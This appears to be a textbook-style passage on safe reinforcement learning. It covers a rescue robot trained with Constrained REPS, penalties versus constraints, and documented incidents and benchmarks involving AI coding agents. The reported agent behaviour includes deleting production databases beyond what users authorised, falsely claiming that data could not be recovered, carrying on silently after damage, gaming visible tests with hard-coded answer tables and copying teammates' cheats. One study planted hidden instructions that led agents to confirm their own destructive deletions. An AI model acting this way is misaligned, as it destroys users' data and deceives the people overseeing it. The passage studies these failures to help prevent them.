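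Each trial as a whole received a separate safety score of 1 or 0. It scored 0 if the robot tipped over, hit the ground or the pallet hard, or struck something with one of its delicate parts, such as a sensor. These events did not directly affect the reward.

### Stuck and safe, fast and unsafe

The two scores can therefore differ in both directions:

| What happens in the trial | Reward | Safety |
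|---|---|---|
| The robot gets stuck in front of the pallet | Low | Safe |
| It tips over while trying to climb | Low | Unsafe |
| It crosses and comes down gently | High | Safe |
| It crosses fast and lands hard | High | Unsafe |

Requiring a minimum distance would rule out the stuck robot but allow the hard landing. In the turbine simulation, a threshold on reward could at least detect damage, because the reward included humming. The rescue robot's reward leaves out impacts, so no threshold on it could reliably separate the two crossings.

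For the crawler in the earthquake ruin, safety meant not getting stuck. In a laboratory, somebody can pull the robot back from the pallet, so getting stuck only counts as poor performance. On a real rescue mission, the designers might have to count the same trial as unsafe.

### A distribution over policies

Each policy in the experiment consists of six numbers. The state consists of the pitch of the robot's body (how far it tilts forwards or backwards) and the height of the terrain about 20 centimetres in front of it. The angle of the front flippers is a weighted sum of these two values plus a constant, which takes three numbers, and the rear flippers use another three.

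The algorithm, Constrained REPS, adds safety to an existing method called relative entropy policy search. It looks for a probability distribution over policies and improves it in rounds:

1. Draw about 150 policies from the current distribution.
2. Run each policy in a simulator and record its reward R and its safety score S.
3. Give each policy a new probability, so that the average reward is as high as possible within certain limits.
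4. Fit a new distribution to the reweighted policies and start again.

One limit applies to the size of each change. If q is the old distribution and p the new one, then

Σ p log(p/q) ≤ ε

The sum on the left, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. A small ε stops the algorithm from putting all the weight on a few policies that happened to do well.

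A separate limit applies to safety:

Σ p (1 − S) ≤ u

The sum is the share of unsafe trials, so a required average safety of 0.8 means u is 0.2. Mechanical limits, such as the largest angle a flipper can reach, take the same form. Breaking these limits is rarely dangerous, because the motor drivers stop the flipper first, but it wastes trials.

With just the limits on change and safety, the solution gives each sampled policy a probability proportional to

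exp((R − d(1 − S)) / η)

where the algorithm calculates both d and η from the trials. An unsafe policy competes as if its reward were lower by d. Suppose a hard landing earns 0.9, a gentle crossing earns 0.7, and η is 0.1. If d is 0, the hard landing gets about 7.4 times the probability of the gentle crossing. If d is 0.4, the ratio is reversed.

The bound therefore works much like a penalty inside the algorithm, except that the designer chooses the acceptable share of unsafe trials and the algorithm calculates the necessary penalty in every round.

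### The toy example

Pecka and colleagues illustrate the calculation with policies that consist of a single number, ω. Reward is highest at ω = 0, but only policies with ω above 0.5 are safe. The starting distribution is normal, with mean and variance both 0.3, so about 36% of the policies drawn from it are safe. An algorithm that maximized only reward would shift the distribution towards 0 and reduce that share.

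With ε set to 0.1 and a required average safety of 0.6, the algorithm reweighted 1,000 samples and reached an average safety of 0.6064. To raise the safe samples' share of the total weight from 36% to 60%, the average safe sample needs about 2.7 times as much weight as the average unsafe one. Among the safe samples, those just above 0.5 gain the most weight because they are closest to the peak of the reward.

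This satisfies the requirement, but about 39% of the new distribution is still unsafe. Ten policies drawn from it and run on a real robot would have less than a 1% chance of all being safe. A bound on the average can steer the search towards safer policies, but it can't ensure that the next policy tried is safe. Pecka and colleagues relied on the simulator to protect the robot from unsafe policies.

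### A simulator that errs towards caution

A simulator is cautious, as the term is used here, if it never classifies as safe a policy that would be unsafe in reality. It may reject policies that are actually safe. A simulator that rejected every policy would also be cautious, so a cautious simulator's usefulness depends on how many safe policies it accepts.

An engineer can make a simulator's predictions more conservative by adding noise to its inputs and outputs. The engineer can also run it with several values of an uncertain quantity, such as the grip between track and soil, and use the worst outcome.

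Pecka and colleagues used a general-purpose physics engine designed for fast, approximate results. They modelled the robot's body as boxes and cylinders and its tracks as conveyor belts, and estimated weights, friction and other quantities by hand. They assumed that the simulator was cautious, but whether it was depended on these estimates.

The university publication list FEL ČVUT's *Mgr. Martin Pecka, Ph.D* includes two attempts to improve on such a simulator. In 2015, Pecka, Zimmermann and Svoboda combined a cautious simulator with a classifier that learned to recognise safe states the simulator had failed to accept. This lets the robot do more, but the classifier can also make mistakes. The 2016 simulator could not easily learn from new data. In 2018, Pecka and three co-authors trained a second model to refine a simulator's output while the robot's policy was learning.

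More recent work often uses many simulated worlds that differ in friction, mass and other properties, and requires the average cost across them to stay within a limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this average can understate the danger. As with the chemical plant's revenue floor, a policy can meet the limit on average and still break it in the one simulated world that matches reality.

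The method adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulated worlds give different predictions of what will happen next. If the penalty is large enough to cover the gap between simulation and reality, the expected cost on the real robot stays within the limit. Nobody can calculate that gap without real data, so the guarantee depends on assuming that the gap is limited and that the designer has made the penalty large enough.

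The method kept two real robots within their limits without any real-world training. But As and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may avoid high-reward behaviour that is safe in reality, just because the simulations disagree about it. Pecka and colleagues' worst-case rule has the same disadvantage.

### With and without the bound

Pecka and colleagues report eight runs in simulation, six with a bound on unsafe trials and two without. In both unbounded runs, average safety fell almost to zero. The robot crossed the pallet faster but hit the ground too hard. One of these runs reached a higher average reward than any bounded run.

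They take this as a sign that the highest-reward policies are unsafe and that the bound correctly kept the algorithm away from them. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on a single run, and the other unbounded run did not earn more than every bounded run. The algorithm searches near its current distribution, so the starting point affects where it ends up. A cautious simulator can also label a fast crossing unsafe when the real robot would have completed it without damage, so some of the lost reward may be due to the simulator's caution.

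The bounded runs typically reached a good reward in about ten rounds. The algorithm then kept the reward high but often failed to meet the safety requirement, and average safety was below the target of 0.8 most of the time. One run that started near a local peak of safety stayed above the target, but its reward rose very slowly.

The failures came mainly from the last step of each round, when the algorithm fits a distribution to the 150 policies it has tried so that it can draw new ones. The new probabilities can satisfy the bound exactly for those 150 policies, but the fitted distribution can still favor unsafe ones. Suppose the safe values of one number lie near 0 and near 1, with only unsafe values in between. A normal curve fitted to both groups peaks at 0.5, in the middle of the unsafe values. On the pallet, the boundary between safe and unsafe policies was complicated, and several very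 different ways of crossing were safe. In two of the bounded runs, the algorithm drew new policies from the weighted samples without fitting a normal curve, and these runs tended to be safer.

Pecka and colleagues argue that missing the target did not endanger the robot, since every policy had to pass the simulator before a real trial. A lower average only meant drawing more candidates. Finding ten safe candidates takes 12 or 13 draws on average if 80% are safe, and 20 if 50% are safe.

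That argument holds only if the simulator never passes an unsafe policy. Otherwise, the average safety of the candidates still matters. Suppose the simulator passes every safe policy and one in 20 unsafe ones. If 80% of candidates are safe, about 1% of the policies that reach the robot are unsafe, but if only 5% of candidates are safe, nearly half of those that reach it are unsafe.

### On real pallets

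For the real trials, Pecka and colleagues took one of the best distributions from the simulator and ran two more rounds. In each round, they drew policies until ten passed the safety check, then tried those ten on the robot.

| Round | Where | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Simulator | 0.80 ± 0.01 |
| 30 | Real robot | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| 31 | Real robot | 0.85 ± 0.05 |

The reward fell when the policies moved to the real robot, then rose above the simulated level after one update with real data. Pecka and colleagues don't say what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations, the rise from 0.73 to 0.85 is too large to plausibly be chance, but if they are standard errors, it could be chance.

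The drop in round 30 also matters for safety because the simulator had overestimated how far the robot would get, and its predictions about impacts came from the same approximate physics. Pecka and colleagues describe the learning process as safe, but even 20 real trials without an accident would be consistent with an accident rate of up to about 14%.

They also compared the new policy with one from an earlier project, whose training had needed many hand-labelled examples. Over ten crossings each, the two policies had almost the same distribution of pitch, and the new one did not produce more dangerous accelerations. This is encouraging, since the new method needed only about 2,000 simulated trials and no labels, but the comparison covers only one older controller and one obstacle.

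In *Manual, Semi or Fully Autonomous Flipper Control?* (2025), Číhala, Pecka and colleagues trained and tested all their controllers in simulation because autonomous controllers still often endanger a real robot on complicated obstacles. An experienced operator who controlled all four flippers by hand made the best crossings.

*Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (Číhala, Sarga and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 automatic controllers, including the 2016 method, in simulation and on a real pallet. The robot's only tracks were its four flippers. On the pallet, the 2016 method never stalled in two sets of ten crossings, but it scored worst for shock, at about 0.76 on a scale where 1 means no shock. The others scored between 0.77 and 0.80.

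The robot therefore got across every time but had the roughest ride, by a small margin. Číhala and colleagues attribute most of the shock to the robot and the terrain, not to the choice of controller. They also took the safety score from the same simulated trial as the reward, so their comparison did not test the cautious simulator.

### Why Pecka and colleagues kept two measures

Their most practical reason for separating safety from reward is that designers usually don't know how to weight the two when adding them together. *Controlling Robot Morphology from Incomplete Measurements* (2016), a related project from the same laboratory, had this problem. Its reward was a weighted sum of a hand-assigned mark for safe or dangerous actions, a penalty for steep pitch and a penalty for rough motion. An action counted as safe if its expected total reward, including discounted later rewards, was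 likely to be positive. If no action was safe enough, the robot stopped and felt the ground with its arm, and if that didn't help, it asked the operator to take over.

According to a footnote in the same work, this assumes that the penalty for danger is high enough and that later rewards are discounted enough. Suppose a dangerous action scores −1 and the three steps after it score 0.5 each, with a discount factor of 0.9. The total is about 0.22, so the dangerous action counts as safe. With a penalty of −2, the total is about −0.78 and the action counts as unsafe. If safety is scored separately, a hard landing makes the trial unsafe no matter how far the robot travels afterwards.

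The designer must still choose a number for the separate bound, but it is easier to interpret than a weight. A required safety of 0.8 means that one trial in five may be unsafe. Without the simulator's check, that would be far too many for an expensive robot. The single score also counts a scraped sensor and an overturned robot as equally bad, whereas weights could rank them. The algorithm accepts several bounds at once, so a designer could set a stricter one for tipping over.

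Pecka and colleagues also argue that designers can reuse a separate safety measure for other tasks. A rule against tipping over and hard impacts should apply equally well to stairs or rubble, even if the reward changes completely. The experiment used only one obstacle, so it did not test this. The algorithm can account for differences between tasks, such as obstacle height, but the researchers left that part unused to keep the experiment simple.

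Their remaining reason is that separate measures make learning simpler, for which they cite earlier work. The eight runs can't confirm this, because none of them replaced the bound with a hand-weighted penalty. The comparison with the older controller can't either, because that controller differed in training data and learning method as well as reward.

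## AI agents on live computer systems: deleted data and gamed tests

Pecka and colleagues could reject a dangerous policy in the simulator before the robot tried it. People who use coding agents often skip that step. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands, and many users let it work directly on production systems, the live ones that customers depend on. Its mistakes damage data rather than machinery. Unlike a rover stuck in a crater, lost data can be restored from a copy, but in practice this depends on who holds the copies and who knows about them.

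### A deleted course platform

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) gives an hour-by-hour account of one such mistake. Grigorev's course platform, DataTalks.Club, ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a second website to the same setup. The agent had advised him to keep the two separate, but he shared the setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

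The setup used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud servers and keeps a list of what it has built. Grigorev had left the list on his old computer. Without it, Terraform began to build everything again, so he stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then copied the old Terraform folder across for comparison. The agent unpacked it without him noticing and replaced the current list with the old one, which included the live platform. The agent then ran a command that removes everything on the list, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items individually.

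The command deleted the servers and a database with two and a half years of students' work. If the current list had still been in place, the same command would have been a reasonable way to remove the duplicates. A rule based only on the command could not have distinguished the two situations, because the difference was in a file.

AWS took a snapshot of the database every night, but the command deleted the snapshots too, and Grigorev saw none in his console. AWS staff found one that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Until then, he had to consider that the data from older courses might be lost for good.

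Neither the agent nor Grigorev, with his own permissions, had a policy that led back to a working platform. Grigorev did have one if asking AWS for help counts, as calling a tow truck does for the robot in the ditch, but he didn't know beforehand that it would work. He has since stopped the agent from running commands. He also set up a nightly job that tests the return policy, to use the term from the rover example, by rebuilding the database from a backup and running a query on it.

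### The same deletion by two routes

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

The hosting company, Railway, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, which works like a password for programs, on the user's machine. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the data.

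PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, had created the token only to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. In a statement quoted by The Daily WTF, he complained that Railway had not warned him that the token could delete volumes. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

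A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. When a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the volume immediately and gave the customer no way to undo it. A designer who modelled "delete the volume" as a single action would therefore have had to give it two results. Deleting the volume through a program also made the backups look unavailable, which explains why Crane reported them as deleted. According to Abdelwahab, Railway later recovered all the data. It also extended the 48-hour period to deletions requested by programs.

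### An agent that was wrong about recovery

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

Lemkin wrote, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that the agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then reported that the agent was wrong and "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, so the accounts differ on how he got the data back but agree that he did. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback covers database changes, so the agent either lacked this information or did not use it.

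This kind of mistake can discourage a user from trying to recover data that still exists. The opposite mistake is probably worse, because an agent or owner who wrongly believes the data is backed up has less reason to be careful. Grigorev admits he relied too much on backups he had never fully tested.

Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving rollbacks and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation protects production data even if the agent mistakes one database for the other. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups restored only part of the data.

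### How often the damage is permanent

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some describe actual harm, while others demonstrate an attack or point out a weakness. Where harm or an attack had occurred and the report made clear whether recovery was possible, the results were:

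| Outcome | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Easy to recover | 31% |
| Recoverable with substantial effort | 29% |
| Partial permanent loss | 17% |
| Total permanent loss | 23% |

Permanent losses probably make up a smaller share of all accidents than of reported ones, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute. The reports also give little reason to rely on agents to alert users. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%.

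An agent can cause harm without damaging any files. If it sends a password to an attacker, restoring a backup can't undo the leak. The owner can still reach an acceptable state by changing the password, unless the attacker has already used it.

Zhong and colleagues propose making more mistakes reversible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and saves snapshots along the way. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

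This comes close to giving an agent the ergodic environment that many exploration algorithms assume, but only for files on the user's own machine. It would not have protected a database on Railway's or Amazon's servers.

### When an agent has to ask

Most coding tools also have rules about when the agent needs a person's permission. Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six tools for reading and editing files:

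| Tool | Files inside the project | Files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |

These rules depend on where a file is, not on whether anyone could restore it. Some of them give the only copy of a file inside the project less protection than a replaceable file outside it. The rules also don't apply to commands that the agent runs in a shell, the text interface to the operating system. Of the 290 reports, 77 involved this gap. Most of the tools therefore also filter shell commands, but a filter that blocks the usual delete command may miss a line of Python that deletes the same file.

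Agents can also act through outside services, often using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them to tools. Under the MCP specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, and a tool counts as destructive unless its maker labels it otherwise. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens in practice, and calls a tool destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

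Either the program that provides the tool or the program in which the user runs the agent could ask for approval. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. Of 41 popular open-source programs for running agents, 32 had no approval step by default. Some toolmakers omit confirmation because they expect the user's program to ask, but many of those programs leave approval to the developers who build on them. Of the 41, only OpenAI's Codex CLI used a tool's labels to decide whether to ask. It asks unless the labels meet its criteria for a safe tool.

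Some tools accept a "confirm" setting in place of a person's answer, and the model can fill in that setting itself. Yao and colleagues asked agents to delete one note and hid, in data the agents read during the task, an instruction to delete another. Four of five low-cost models carried out the extra deletion in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. When the tool required confirmation and the hidden text did not mention the setting, 127 of 169 attempts at the extra deletion still succeeded because the model had confirmed its own action.

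If the 25 applications in the study asked for approval before running any tool without a "safe" label, the share of cases in which a destructive tool could run without enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. However, the applications would also ask about 82.6% of the harmless tools that the researchers' software had flagged as possibly destructive, up from 32.5%. Zhong and colleagues warn that people who see too many such requests start approving them without reading them.

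A narrower definition could reduce the number of requests, but it must specify which actions count. A rule written for the experiments in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) counts emptying a file as permanent deletion, even if a backup exists. It does not count overwriting a file with new content, which a separate rule covers. Ignoring backups is cautious, and Grigorev's experience suggests it is sensible. But a developer who adopted only the deletion rule would miss many harmful operations, since writing to files accounted for 44% of those in Zhong and colleagues' reports and deletion for 39%.

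Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, instead sort actions into five classes by how reversible they are. An action's class can depend on the details of the call, and the rules state what copy of the earlier state someone must have kept. In recorded runs, they could trace 29 attacks to a specific action, and their guard stopped that action for approval in all 29. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing stopped 18. The guard added nine approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs. In separate experiments with files and databases, recovery also depended on what had changed since the copy was made, so an action can become harder to undo after the agent has taken it.

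### Doing the task and damaging something else

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents do such things without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 scenarios in which an agent can finish an ordinary task without exceeding what the user authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file that is the only copy of the company's production passwords. In the paper's illustration, three of four agents deleted the password file.

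Over about 7,500 runs, the agents exceeded their authority in 5.4% to 27.7% of cases with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, depending on the model and tool. The rate was 0.2% to 4.5% with OpenHands, which the study ran in a mode that asks before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the tools. The rate therefore depends heavily on the program around the model, and a safety score for the model alone could mislead.

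The prompt's wording also mattered. In a set of matched scenarios, Claude Code never exceeded what the user had authorised when the prompt listed it, but did so in 17.1% of them when the list was missing. Most users don't write such lists, and someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder may not remember that it contains passwords.

The benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases on file-management tasks. In an example from another benchmark, *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was told to archive some files and then to delete far more. It obeyed without asking, deleted the archive it had just made and reported success. The agent nominally had permission, but the benchmark counts the action as a failure because such an odd request may well be a mistake.

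Qu and colleagues note that an agent can delete the passwords and still pass every test of whether it tidied the folder. Like the distance reward for the rescue robot, these tests measure the task correctly but leave out the damage.

### Scoring well without doing the task

A reward can also be a poor measure of the task. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20% higher on average than human players, though it never finished the race.

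For coding agents, the points are usually automated tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination, which the written specification also required. If s_visible and s_hidden are the shares of tests passed, the study's measure of cheating is

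Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, scores on the hidden tests were 43 to 48 percentage points lower than on the visible ones. The largest gaps grew with the size of the program and reached 100 points on some of the longest tasks. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test inputs to the expected answers.

The table is clearly a cheat, but a gap can also come from honest code whose parts don't work together. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, which means scoring well without achieving the real goal. Counting both may explain why they found smaller gaps in stronger models, while *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that stronger models generally cheated more. No honest solution can pass in *ImpossibleBench*, so an agent that is just bad at programming isn't counted as cheating.

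Vaid (2026) used a similar design in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each programming problem came with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, and their instructions forbade writing code to get round the test. The agents working alone used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of them broke the rule.

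Vaid then told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated. Of 68 agents in teams that had neither that sentence nor earlier work to look at, 4 cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Nobody was training the models during the experiment, so the test results were not strictly a reward, but they played a similar role. All the agents had a written rule that the result was unwanted, but for many of them a sentence about what would count as success was enough to outweigh it.

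The two faults in a reward need different repairs:

| What the agent does | Task done? | Damage elsewhere? | Score | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies the folder and deletes the only passwords | Yes | Yes | High | A separate safety check |
| Writes a table of answers instead of a compiler | No | No | High on visible tests | Better tests of the task |

A constraint against losing data would not rule out the fake compiler, because the agent has destroyed nothing, and better tests of tidiness would not protect the passwords. But the distinction between these failures depends on how people describe the task. If "tidy the folder" means "remove only what I don't need", the agent that deleted the passwords also failed at the task, and a test that passed it was wrong.

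### Undoing a cheat

A fake compiler earns a high reward and is unwanted, but it is usually easy to remove if someone notices it before customers use it. It is therefore unsafe under the informal criterion only if being unwanted is enough by itself.

A cheat can become harder to undo when other agents copy it. Vaid had some agents work in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

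As with the box in the corner, whether the state is recoverable depends on what we count as part of it. The code can go back to exactly what it was, but the agents have still seen the cheat. Vaid gave agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Reversing most of the effect therefore required discarding the agent's memory of the conversation as well as its code.

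## The proposal to express everything unwanted as low reward

The boat that circled a lagoon and the rescue robot that landed hard both scored well because their designers had left something out of the reward. One could argue that every such case has the same explanation. A correct reward is already low in any state people don't want, so if an unwanted state doesn't have low reward, the designer wrote the reward badly. On this view, the designer doesn't need a separate measure of safety and only has to find the missing penalty and add it.

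Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues defend this position in *ROSARL* (2023). A constraint needs a cost function that marks the unsafe states, and they point out that writing one can be as hard as writing a reward. A designer who can mark those states might as well give them low reward and train the agent with an ordinary algorithm.

The proposal can also account for the turbine example, in which rewards were high several steps before unavoidable damage. An agent maximises its total future reward, so a large enough penalty on the damage lowers the expected total in every state that leads to it. The designer only has to penalise the harm itself, and the agent can learn which states lead to it. On this view, an unwanted state must have a low expected total, but its immediate reward can be high.

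### The reward hypothesis and its conditions

The general form of the proposal is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, received step by step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

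- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
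- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

Continuity is the most uncomfortable of the axioms for safety. Let X be delivering a parcel, Y not delivering it and Z killing a pedestrian. Continuity requires that the person accept some nonzero chance of killing a pedestrian in order to deliver the parcel. Anyone who allows delivery vans on the road accepts such a chance, though it sounds monstrous. Someone who tolerates no risk at all violates the axiom, and no finite penalty can match all of that person's preferences.

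Completeness can also fail. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means rejecting goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. A designer who cannot say how many delivered parcels would make up for a broken heirloom has no basis for setting the penalty for breaking it.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose a robot can take route A, which earns 10 but has a 10% chance of leading to an unwanted state, or route B, which earns 6 and is safe. With a penalty of p for reaching the unwanted state, route A is worth 10 − 0.1p on average, so the robot chooses B only if p is above 40. If A's chance of leading to the unwanted state is 1%, the penalty has to be above 400. In both cases the threshold is the difference in reward divided by the difference in risk.

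An enormous penalty works as a precaution if B is perfectly safe. But if B has a 0.1% chance of leading to the unwanted state and A has a 1% chance, a large enough penalty makes standing still the robot's best option, since it earns nothing but carries no risk.

| Penalty | Value of A | Value of B | Value of standing still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 5.9 | 0 | A |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 0 | B |
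| 10,000 | −90 | −4 | 0 | Standing still |

Any penalty between about 445 and 6,000 makes the robot take B. A suitable penalty therefore exists, but the designer needs a rough idea of the risks to find it.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a formula for a penalty that is large enough. If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the reward for an unsafe state should be just below

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

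D is the largest average number of steps the agent could take to reach an end state. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1. With rewards from −0.1 to 1, a D of 20 and a C of 0.5, the reward for the unsafe state must be below −44. If C falls to 0.05, the reward must be below −440, for the same reason that the penalty for route A rose from 40 to 400.

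They prove that a penalty beyond this level makes the best policy minimise the chance of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the task. Their further claim that any smaller penalty fails is too strong. Suppose a goal two steps away gives a reward of 1, and each earlier step gives a reward of -0.01. The agent will head for the goal even if the unsafe state has no penalty, although their formula sets the minimum penalty at about 2.

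Nangue Tasse and colleagues consider only policies that eventually reach an end state, which rules out standing still. They also treat all unsafe states as equally bad, though they acknowledge that breaking a vase should count for less than hitting a baby.

Delay also increases the penalty, because discounting shrinks a punishment that arrives late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that receives a penalty C at every step after it fails. The agent avoids unsafe actions if

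C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where H is the longest that failure can take once it is unavoidable. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ of 0.95, C must exceed 0.67 if H is 10 steps and 168 if H is 100.

The penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) simulated a satellite that had to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching the right orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they instead rewarded the satellite for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be 111. This second scheme also gave the satellite reward in states from which it was bound to fail.

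### The same choice with a constraint

The standard alternative is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost c, which here is 1 in an unwanted state and 0 elsewhere, and a limit β. The agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ β

Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is a 0.5% chance of the unwanted state. Route A is forbidden whether its risk is 10% or 1%. Route B is allowed at a risk of 0.1%, and the robot takes it because 6 is better than nothing. The designer can write the objective without knowing these risks and doesn't have to change the limit when they change, but the agent still has to estimate them.

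A limit on risk can also give strange results. The robot would refuse a route with a 0.51% risk even if it earned a million, but would accept a 0.49% risk to earn 6.01 instead of 6. If people would accept trades like the first and refuse trades like the second, a penalty describes what they want better than a limit does.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) recommends penalties for preferences people are willing to trade off and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. It also argues that constraints make it easier to hold designers accountable. Anyone can check whether a robot meets a limit of 0.5%, and raising the limit is a visible change. In the table above, lowering the penalty from 1,000 to 300 would send the robot back to route A, but the change could look like routine tuning.

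### When the two give the same policy

With the original numbers, allowing no risk leads to route B, and so does any penalty above 40. Massiani and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems where the result of each action is certain and there is an upper limit on how long failure can take once it is unavoidable. In these problems, some finite penalty and every larger one give the same best policies as a ban on failure.

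The agreement ends when the limit allows some risk. Suppose A has a 10% risk, B has none and the limit is 5%. The best policy is to pick each route at random half the time, which earns 8 on average. No penalty makes this the only optimal policy. With a penalty below 40, the robot always takes A, and above 40 it always takes B. At exactly 40 the routes are equally good, so every mixture is optimal, including always taking A. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

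An engineer might not want a robot that tosses a coin, but a penalty can still fail to match the constraint when random choices are ruled out. If we add a route C that earns 7 with a 5% risk, the constraint selects C as the best single route within the limit. A penalty would have to be below 20 for C to beat B, and above 60 for C to beat A, so no penalty selects C. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for a smooth problem, minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε for x between 0 and π/2. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but with a fixed penalty on sin x the minimum is always at one end of the range.

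A defender of reward can reply that a constraint like this is irrational. Under the 5% limit, the designer prefers B to A. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and stays at home if it lands tails. Taking A on heads has a 5% risk overall and earns 5, while taking B on heads earns 3, so the designer now prefers A. This reversal violates the independence axiom, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar one to show that constrained problems can fall outside the reward hypothesis. The reply is partly convincing, because the limit, like the chemical plant's revenue floor, lets safe days make up for dangerous ones.

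The defender can also put the limit into a single reward, but this requires redefining the state to include the remaining risk allowance, as in the rover example. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a 2024 method that does this. The method doesn't penalize the agent until its allowance runs out, then penalizes it for the whole accumulated cost in a single step. This creates a jump in the reward that the agent's value estimates have to reproduce.

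### "Always be able to return" as a reward

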